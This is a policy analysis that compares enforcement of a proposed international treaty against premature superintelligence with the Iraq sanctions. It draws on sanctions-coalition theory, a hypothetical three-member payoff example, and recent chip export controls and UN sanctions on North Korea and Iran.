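Governments have signed no agreement of this kind, so a comparison with Iraq has to start from a draft. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide halt to AI development above a set amount of computing. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop anyone from building superhuman AI under present conditions, published a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its fifteen articles include terms for dealing with a breach.

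Their draft limits training, the long computation that produces an AI model. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would move nearly all specialised AI chips into monitored sites. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other countries later.

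If one member accuses another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, Protective Actions come only after trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

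Suppose a state trains a forbidden system and refuses to stop. The other members stop selling it AI chips and renting it computing time, and if that fails they restrict wider trade. How long would they keep this up? *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions that did most to divide the Security Council over Iraq.

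### Why sanctions coalitions fail

Sanctions ought to work better when more countries join, but earlier statistical studies had found no such effect, and some had found the opposite. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tested three possible reasons on episodes from 1914 to 1990:

- Governments look for partners mainly in the hardest disputes, where the target would not give in anyway.
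- Partners can agree only on a rigid principle, which rules out a compromise with the target.
- Partners agree to the sanctions and later desert.

He found little support for the first two and more for desertion. Cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile countries, and appeals to sovereignty did not make sanctions last longer.

Drezner's main example is the American grain embargo of 1980, a response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it, the other big grain exporters promised not to take advantage of it. Within days, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and then Canada also began selling more grain. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year, and in 1981 President Reagan lifted the embargo. Drezner calls breaking such a promise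 backsliding. It spreads because each government's reason for taking part depends partly on how many others do.

Smuggling by private traders mattered less. Sanctions cost the target more as cooperation widened, from about 1 percent of its national income when one country acted alone to 3.6 percent with the most partners, so smuggling did not cancel out the effect of extra partners. Targets held out anyway, probably because they expected the coalition to break up.

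The pattern changed when an international organisation backed the sanctions. According to Drezner, an organisation can pay wavering members, as happened with Jordan and Turkey over Iraq. It also reassures each government that the others are keeping to the sanctions, and lets ministers tell lobbyists at home that leaving would also damage the organisation.

His coefficients imply a modest benefit, however. Added up, they put the widest coalitions without an organisation's backing about 1.8 points below a country acting alone on the model's index of concessions, and the widest with backing only about 0.5 above. The backing mostly kept cooperation from backfiring. Only 24 episodes had it, and organisations may tend to back sanctions their members already care about, so the members' resolve may explain part of the result.

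Iraq fits the theory only in part. The UN's backing helped hold the votes together, since no permanent member vetoed the sanctions, but Iraq's neighbours stopped enforcing them properly. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014) adds that small organisations such as the European Union should secure their members' cooperation much better than the UN does. A council of two would be about as small as possible, but its embargo would still depend on many countries outside it.

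### An accounting rule

Drezner's theory and the four explanations for Iraq fit into one simple rule. The rule is a simplification made for this comparison and comes from neither Drezner nor the MIRI draft. A member keeps enforcing the sanctions as long as

security gain + compensation > lost trade + the target's inducements + political cost

All five are yearly amounts in the same unit. The security gain counts only the safety that depends on the member's own enforcement. If the embargo would hold just as well without that member, the gain is close to zero, however dangerous the AI program is. Compensation includes payments and any benefit the member would lose by leaving. The commercial explanation concerns lost trade and the target's inducements, while the humanitarian, sovereignty and unilateral-force explanations concern the political cost.

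Scher and colleagues believe that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and a government that agreed with them would put up with almost any loss of trade. But it might still leave the coalition if it thought the embargo would succeed or fail whatever it did. Scher and colleagues also expect to attract some countries with access to AI infrastructure and to press others with sanctions, and members that joined for those reasons may not share the fear at all.

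The rule also assumes that a large enough benefit can outweigh any objection. This would not hold for a government that would never accept an unauthorised strike. But France objected to unauthorised force in Iraq and then used it over Kosovo, which suggests that some governments that sound absolute would make exceptions.

### Who would leave, and why

| Explanation | Who leaves first | When | Warning | Remedy |
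|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Members that trade most with the target or can supply what it lacks | Soon after the target makes an offer | The target offers one member unusually good prices or future contracts | Compensate exposed members early; make access to chips depend on enforcement |
| Humanitarian | Members whose voters follow conditions in the target country | After months or years of broad sanctions | Independent reports of failing hospitals and utilities | Limit sanctions to chips and large-scale computing; exempt essential services; pay for independent surveys |
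| Sovereignty | Members that dislike sanctions in general or fear being next | When the target completes a task and gets nothing for it | Requests for deadlines and benchmarks; abstentions | List the tasks; give partial relief for each; let sanctions expire unless members renew them |
| Unilateral force | Members that accept sanctions but had no say in a strike | Within days of the strike | Statements that the sanctions do not authorise force | Require a separate vote on force; keep inspectors' findings from military planners |

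**Commercial costs.** Almost anyone could buy Iraqi oil, but a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and the equipment to produce them. A coalition against an AI program would therefore have few suppliers to compensate, but each could demand high compensation because the target would need only one of them to keep selling to it.

Threatening to punish deserters works poorly because, as Drezner points out, a coalition has little reason to carry out the threat once a member has left. The threat is more credible if deserters automatically lose a benefit. The MIRI draft contains such a benefit, since only parties to the agreement could own large clusters of AI chips. But Article XI only lets the Council "call for" sanctions, and Article I only requires members to assist or not impede reasonable measures against non-parties, so a member that kept trading with a violator might lose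 nothing. The draft would be stronger if it made access to chips depend on joining the embargo.

**Humanitarian harm** depends on how much the sanctions cover and how long they last. A ban on new AI chips would do little immediate harm to civilians. If members widened it to general trade after a year without results, the harm would grow, and the humanitarian explanation predicts that protests against the sanctions would grow too.

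**Sovereignty costs.** The draft has a gap here. Anyone who takes Protective Actions must state the conditions for stopping and stop once those conditions hold. But these rules cover sabotage, seizures and strikes, and the trade sanctions that come earlier have no equivalent. If the Council had to agree to withdraw its call for sanctions, either the United States or China could refuse, which would recreate the reverse veto. (A member could still stop on its own, since the Council only calls for sanctions.)

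Other treaties offer little help. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed the termination terms of major arms-control and environmental agreements and found that they mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early, and that none set criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Finke asks how an agreement should relax its own limits, not how to lift sanctions on a violator, but the problem is similar. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. Finke also warns that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

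The two drafts set different terms for withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its chip clusters. Their version protects the other states better, but a government that foresees a dispute might prefer to hide chips rather than announce its withdrawal.

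Sanctions with an expiry date would intrude less on sovereignty, but the target could wait for them to end. Finke raises a similar worry that developers who expected the agreement itself to lapse could spend the time preparing. The best compromise seems to be a short, renewable term with a published list of tasks, so that the target knows how to earn relief and no single state can keep the sanctions in place with a reverse veto.

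Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence could attack a forbidden AI program without a prior vote. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as aggression, and the Council would review it afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, it could hardly condemn an attack by the United States or China.

Scher and colleagues want these terms in writing because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. They also forbid regime change, territorial gains and permanent occupation, which would have answered part of the French, Russian and Chinese complaint about Iraq. But they count Operation Desert Fox among their precedents. Advance consent would probably soften, but not prevent, the reaction to a strike, because members could still dispute what they had agreed to, as Security Council members did over the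 1998 warnings to Iraq.

### A coalition of three

Suppose three members enforce a chip embargo. The Leader is the target's main rival, the Supplier makes equipment for chip factories, and the Trader is a small country that could re-export chips through its ports. The amounts below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Security gain | Lost trade | Political cost | Surplus at the start | Surplus if the target offers the Trader 6 | Surplus if the Leader strikes alone |
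|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Supplier | 40 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| Trader | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

At the start, the Leader, the Supplier and the Trader all have a reason to enforce the embargo, which is worth 155 to them together. The target then offers the Trader contracts worth 6, and the Trader leaves. Chips now reach the target through the Trader's ports, so the Supplier's restraint achieves less. If its security gain falls from 40 to 28, it no longer covers the Supplier's costs of 30, and the Supplier leaves too. Acting alone, the Leader might gain only 20 from an embargo that costs it 25, so it also gives up, and the embargo ends.

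The Leader could have prevented this by paying the Trader 4, which would have kept the Trader's surplus at 1 and reduced the Leader's to 71. The target could raise its offer, but the Leader has much more to spend. However, the Leader has to pay before the Trader signs a contract, and the Supplier may then threaten to leave to get paid too. If the Trader would instead lose access to AI chips worth 4 by leaving, it would stay without payment.

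The collapse also depends on how much each departure weakens the others' efforts. If the Supplier's security gain had fallen only to 31, the Supplier would have stayed and the embargo would have lost just one small port. Controls on re-exports could therefore do as much to hold this coalition together as a payment to the Trader.

A strike changes the order in which members leave. Suppose the Leader bombs one of the target's data centres without asking the others, which adds 12 to the Supplier's political cost and 2 to the Trader's. The Supplier now leaves first, although nobody has offered it anything. In theory, the Leader could win it back with a payment of 3, but ministers who took money to accept a bombing might face even more anger at home, which would raise the Supplier's political cost again.

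Without a strike, sanctions with no defined end would drive the Supplier out of the coalition more slowly. If its political cost rose by 3 each year, its surplus would fall from 10 to 1 after three years and below zero in the fourth, when it would leave. No payment to the Trader would prevent that, but an agreed list of tasks for ending the sanctions might.

### Where the comparison with Iraq breaks down

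Iraq had no seat on the body that judged it, but the United States and China could each vote on an accusation against themselves under the MIRI draft, which has no rule excluding an accused member. If either broke the agreement, it could block the finding, the inspection and the call for sanctions. It could also veto a resolution in the UN Security Council. The other members would then have to act without an international organisation, in the kind of loose coalition that Drezner found less effective than a country acting alone. Barring the accused from voting would solve this in theory, but the United States and China, whose membership matters most, might then refuse to sign. The lessons of Iraq apply best when the violator is a smaller state and the United States and China agree about it.

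The target could also offer its partners the forbidden system itself. Foreign companies wanted Iraq's oil, and France, Russia and China did not oppose the sanctions to get Iraq's weapons. But an AI program might produce valuable medicines, software or military plans, and the target could promise its partners a share of these. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects a dangerous system to be highly capable, which would tempt governments despite the risks, and expects people to disagree about how large the risks are.

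This would let the target offer larger inducements as its program succeeded, and they would be easy to deliver. According to Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, the files for the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A government could rejoin the Iraq embargo by ending its oil purchases, but nobody could be sure that a government had deleted every copy of an AI model.

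Commercial interest could also hold a coalition together. Companies that compete with the target's AI industry would gain customers from its exclusion, much as Saudi Arabia sold more oil while Iraq was under sanctions. Chip makers would lose sales, so the same country could have some firms that favored the sanctions and others that opposed them. A government whose companies profited would be slow to leave the coalition, but it might also resist lifting the sanctions after the target had complied. Other members could then object to the sanctions on sovereignty grounds.

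Civilians would normally suffer much less from a chip embargo than Iraqis did from the oil embargo. A country without new AI chips could still pay for wheat and antibiotics and run the chips it already had. But if its hospitals, banks or power companies depended on AI services that run on foreign computers, cutting off those services could hurt people within hours. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI as one of the factors that could make restraint politically difficult.

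Sanctions would also be less effective and more harmful if they came after the model was trained. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can then run it. If the coalition acted before training finished, it could concentrate on a few giant sites. Afterwards it would have to control small clusters too, including many that serve civilians.

Chips with built-in controls could enforce an embargo almost automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chips that slow down or stop if nobody renews their licence, though it classes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which several countries must approve each renewal. The target would gain little by bribing one of them, because any other could still refuse. But one country could keep the chips switched off indefinitely,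 just as the United States could keep a contract for Iraq on hold. Such a system would reduce the danger to the coalition from commercial interests but increase the danger from objections over sovereignty.

Finally, an AI program could advance faster than the coalition can restrict it. As researchers find better methods, training a model of a given ability takes less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical reduction of about threefold a year, while the estimates that Barnett collects range from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²² after about four years. At the sixtyfold rate, the same reduction would take less than fourteen months. Sixteen high-end chips could perform 10²² operations in around a week, and the draft lets anyone do so without approval.

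France, Russia and China began to challenge the Iraq sanctions openly after about four years. A coalition against an AI program could stay together just as long and still fail, because the target would no longer need the chips it withheld. This calculation probably exaggerates how quickly this would happen. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, and a target cut off from foreign researchers might progress slowly. They also set the 10²⁴ limit below the level they considered dangerous, so passing it would use up a safety margin but would not by itself mean catastrophe.

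If the target needed only months to finish its system, a well-aimed bribe or an unpopular strike could break the coalition within that time, while humanitarian and sovereignty objections would have had little time to build. But the agreement might have to last for decades, and a dispute with one violator could continue for years, as Iraq's did. In that case, the lack of a way to end the sanctions would become a serious weakness.

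## Tests of those predictions in chip controls and recent UN sanctions

American limits on selling AI chips to China are the closest thing so far to an embargo on an AI program, but they do not enforce an international agreement. China broke no treaty by buying chips or training models, and there is no set of steps it could complete to have the limits lifted. Washington restricts the sales because it fears military uses and wants to stay ahead. The controls are therefore weak evidence about how long states would punish a violation, but better evidence about what suppliers do when a powerful ally asks them to give up sales. The UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran enforce rules that the Security Council agreed on, and both have lost Russian support.

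### The Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. It is the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet machines that make the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has barred it from exporting some of its machines to China since 2019, according to The Independent's *Dutch semiconductor machine export restrictions to come into force in September*. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and American chipmaking tools to China. Chinese factories could have replaced many of those tools with Dutch and Japanese ones, so Washington pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales too.

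Japan and the Netherlands both did so within a year. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began to require them for some older deep ultraviolet machines on 1 September. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, cited national security in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Her government called the measure "country neutral", but few people doubted that it was aimed at China.

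The Dutch government added more machines to its export controls a year later. ASML (2024) said it would now apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American one, for licences to ship two of its older models. Washington had claimed the right to license these machines even though a Dutch company built them. The Dutch government regained that decision by tightening its own rules. This suggests that a government may accept a restriction more easily when it controls the licences itself.

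Both countries had large sales to China at stake. About a third of ASML's 2025 revenue came from China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, earned more than 40 percent of its revenue there in the year to March 2024. The commercial explanation predicts that countries this exposed should be the first to abandon the controls, yet three years later both still enforce them.

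This weakens the commercial explanation less than it seems to, because the controls cost the suppliers little at first. Chinese factories bought older machines in large numbers, and China's share of ASML's machine sales roughly doubled from 2022 to 2023. That share has since fallen, but demand from AI companies elsewhere has more than made up for it, so no one had to compensate ASML. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide around 20 percent of its sales in 2026, yet its third-quarter sales reached a record €11.7 billion.

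The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would be a harder test. It would press allies to adopt American rules on chipmaking equipment or face American restrictions, and would stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk and that the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to comply.

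The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that his country "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went much too far. He warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. His objection concerns both money and Dutch sovereignty. Over Iraq, by contrast, France, Russia and China complained about outside control of the country under sanctions. A coalition leader that forces its partners to take part can evidently create a second sovereignty problem, inside the coalition.

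### Washington changes its own rules

While the Netherlands and Japan kept their controls, the United States repeatedly changed its own. In April 2025 it effectively stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits, by requiring a licence. That summer it allowed the sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

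The Commerce Department made this official in January 2026, when it began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips that went to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and a 25 percent tariff applied to eligible chips that passed through the United States.

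The decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. It also followed a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, so commercial interest was probably not the only reason. Still, it reverses the order in the example of the Leader, the Supplier and the Trader. There the Leader gained the most from the embargo and gave up last, whereas in reality the Leader loosened its rules while its suppliers held on. The example left out companies like Nvidia, which can change their own government's policy without any offer from abroad. (Washington did keep back Nvidia's newer chips. The H200 is two generations behind the best.)

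Even with American permission, few chips reached China at first. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had licenses but deliveries were negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. Huang, the strongest advocate of the sales, had left the company a week earlier.

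Chinese import restrictions may be part of the explanation. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, but the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip because it wanted to depend less on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

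China turned away chips that it could legally buy, although its companies were short of computing power, so that its own chip industry would have customers. This doesn't fit the predictions, which depended on the target wanting the withheld goods and bribing someone to supply them. A large country that expected sanctions on an AI program could build up its own chip industry in the same way years in advance. By the time the coalition imposed an embargo, there might be little left for it to withhold.

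### Rented chips

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing time from a data centre in another country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this, which it said was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

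According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes at least 10,000 chips, so the rule covers far smaller projects.

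The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. These countries are in the Trader's position, and Washington has chosen to restrict their supply instead of paying them to cooperate. Nobody can yet know how well this works, because the rule was not due to take effect until 19 November.

China's foreign ministry called the new restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the United States had overstretched the idea of national security, interfered in China's trade with other countries, and unjustifiably suppressed China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened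 countermeasures and said the restrictions broke with what Trump and Xi had agreed.

Guo's point about other countries' trade has some merit. The rule governs what a Malaysian data centre may rent to a Chinese customer, and neither country agreed to it. Washington can answer that it controls only its own technology, and that the existing limits would achieve little if anyone could rent the same chips in Malaysia. If China had signed an agreement not to train certain models and then broken it, the objection about consent would be much weaker.

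### Russia's veto on North Korea

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 for testing a nuclear weapon, and Russia and China voted for every extension up to 2017. A UN panel of experts investigated violations from 2009. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained.

Russia's stated reason was mostly about sovereignty. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the sanctions had lost touch with reality and that the panel served Western interests. Russia had asked for a time limit on the sanctions, and China spoke in favour of the idea. Such a request is the warning sign that the sovereignty explanation predicts.

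But Russia had voted to renew the same panel in March 2023, when the sanctions were just as open-ended. It was already fighting in Ukraine and under heavy Western sanctions, so general anger at the West had not been enough to make it veto the renewal either. In the following months North Korea began sending Russia large quantities of artillery shells, according to American and South Korean officials. These shipments violated sanctions that Russia had helped pass, and the panel was investigating them.

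The shells explain the timing much better than anything else does. They fit the commercial explanation if it covers any valuable goods the target can offer, though Russia wanted them for a war, not for profit. The humanitarian explanation fits badly. Russian diplomats had warned in 2022 that tighter sanctions threatened North Korean citizens, but closing the panel did not help feed them.

China's behaviour is hard to explain by commercial interest alone, because China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's legal trade but abstained rather than vetoing. Perhaps it was content to let Russia cast the veto, as an American official had said of China and France during the smart sanctions dispute.

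The rules also made the veto easy. The sanctions have no end date, so the reverse veto protects them, but the panel needed a new vote every year, which gave Russia an annual chance to abolish it. Russia had ended the UN sanctions on Mali the same way in August 2023, by vetoing their yearly renewal, while mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group were fighting there for the Malian government.

Giving sanctions on an AI program an expiry date has a serious drawback, because a single member with a veto could end them for its own reasons by blocking their renewal. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting a large majority renew the sanctions. It could also make the inspectors permanent and let only the penalties expire, which is the opposite of the arrangement for North Korea.

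In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own team to replace the panel. The team published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. It can collect and publish evidence without Russian consent, but it has no UN authority and has not stopped the trade.

### Iran and the sanctions that a veto could not stop

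In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the Council suspended its sanctions with Resolution 2231. The resolution, which Russia and China both supported, contained a procedure known as snapback for bringing them back:

1. A country that had signed the nuclear agreement tells the Council that Iran has seriously broken it.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
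3. If no such resolution passes, all the old sanctions return.

A veto could therefore only restore the sanctions, because it would block the resolution needed to keep them lifted. To pass that resolution, Russia and China needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

France, Germany and Britain began the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted to keep the sanctions relief. A week later the same four voted for a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months. The sanctions returned that weekend, and the European Union and Britain quickly restored them in their own law.

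Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European countries had skipped the agreement's process for settling disputes and had failed to meet their own commitments. In October they and Iran told the UN that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired. The text of the resolution more clearly supported the Europeans, since it required only a notification and 30 days without a contrary vote. But the Russian and Chinese complaint about unmet commitments was understandable, because Iran had lost most of the promised trade after the United States left the agreement in 2018.

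Snapback restored the legal duty to apply the sanctions, but each government still had to tell its own customs officers and banks to apply them. The UN's sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, so Russia and China can also obstruct investigations there. The state newspaper Iran Daily pointed to this advantage after the votes.

In 2020 the United States claimed to have triggered the same procedure by itself, although it had already left the agreement. Nearly every other Council member, including Britain and France, rejected the claim, and hardly anyone enforced the sanctions. In 2025 more governments accepted the procedure, so more of them enforced the sanctions.

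Iran is a poor case for telling the explanations apart, because several of them fit. China buys most of Iran's oil, and the returning arms embargo affected Russian weapons sales. American and Israeli forces had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without Council approval. Russia and China also called the European move an abuse of the Council's authority. But trade alone cannot explain Russia's behavior, because Moscow cancelled an air defence sale to Iran worth about $800 million after the Council tightened the sanctions in 2010.

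The bombing is more informative about the three Europeans. According to the unilateral-force explanation, members that had no say in a strike should leave the coalition within days. France, Germany and Britain instead restored the sanctions three months after the bombing. They shared the American aim of stopping Iran from building a nuclear weapon, and France had stayed in the Kosovo war for a similar reason. An unauthorised strike seems to drive away governments that already doubt its purpose, and to have much less effect on the rest.

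The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Trump said that he, Xi and President Vladimir Putin might meet and discuss ending the Iran war, but Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, thought China was unlikely to cut its purchases of Iranian oil by much. Those purchases are a limited test of UN enforcement, because American sanctions ban buying Iranian oil but the restored UN sanctions do not.

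### How Russian and Chinese attitudes have changed

The vetoes and refusals are part of a longer-term change. The table gives the share of each country's Council speeches on UN sanctions that Peez and Scherzinger classified as opposing sanctions.

| | 1992–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2019 | 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 33% | 20% | 47% | 66% |
| China | 55% | 30% | 34% | 42% |

The language model's classifications matched a human reader's on about 76 percent of 100 sampled speeches. With that much error, the recent rise in Chinese opposition could be partly noise, but the rise in Russian opposition is too large to dismiss that way. China has certainly become more vocal, giving 46 speeches on UN sanctions in 2022 after never giving more than 17 in a year before 2019.

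Peez and Scherzinger date Russia's turn to between 2011 and 2014. In 2011 Russia let the Council authorise force to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow the government. In 2014 Western countries sanctioned Russia itself after it annexed Crimea. The Libyan intervention supports the unilateral-force explanation, and the sanctions on Russia support the part of the sovereignty explanation about members that fear being next. The war in Syria, where Russia protected an ally, began in the same period, so we cannot tell from the dates which of these events mattered most.

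Their results for other countries are more encouraging for an AI agreement. Elected Council members from outside the West opposed UN sanctions in only about 10 percent of their speeches, and did not clearly become more opposed in recent years. The same countries increasingly criticised sanctions that the Council had not approved. More of them would probably support an embargo that enforced an agreed rule than have supported the American chip controls.

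Speeches can still exaggerate how far cooperation has collapsed. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* warned that the UN arms embargo on South Sudan might lapse in May 2025. The Council renewed it with nine votes, the minimum needed, while Russia and China abstained. Russia had no interest in South Sudan comparable to its arms supply from North Korea or its client government in Mali.

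### The American and Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China would have to lead any agreement like the MIRI draft. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks would begin by November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, outlined an agenda that included testing advanced models before release and preserving human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working.

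Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI on the same visit.

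Neither government has announced inspections to verify these promises or penalties for breaking them. The talks show that both governments see some shared danger, which is necessary for an agreement. But the talks provide almost no evidence that either would give up trade to punish a violator, and none that either would accept a judgement against itself.

### Which predictions held up

| Prediction | Evidence | Result |
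|---|---|---|
| A valuable offer from the target draws a member away | Russia ended the North Korea panel after receiving shells | Supported |
| The suppliers with the most to lose leave first | The Netherlands and Japan kept their controls while the United States relaxed its own | Failed so far, though the suppliers' losses were small |
| Members object to sanctions with no end date | Russia and China asked for a time limit on North Korea | Partly supported; Russia had renewed the panel without one |
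| An unauthorised strike quickly drives members away | Three European countries restored sanctions on Iran after the bombing | Failed for countries that shared the aim |
| Expiry dates help to hold a coalition together | Single vetoes ended the Mali sanctions and the North Korea panel | Failed where one member could block renewal |
| Broad sanctions lead to humanitarian objections | The chip controls leave ordinary trade alone | Untested |
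| Paying exposed members keeps them in | Washington has mostly used pressure | Untested |

The MATCH Act may soon provide a better test of the commercial prediction. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress expects to take up in December 2026. If it passes and the Dutch government then imposes equally strict rules under its own law, the dispute was mainly about who sets the rules. If the Dutch government refuses, the more likely reason is the value of ASML's Chinese business.
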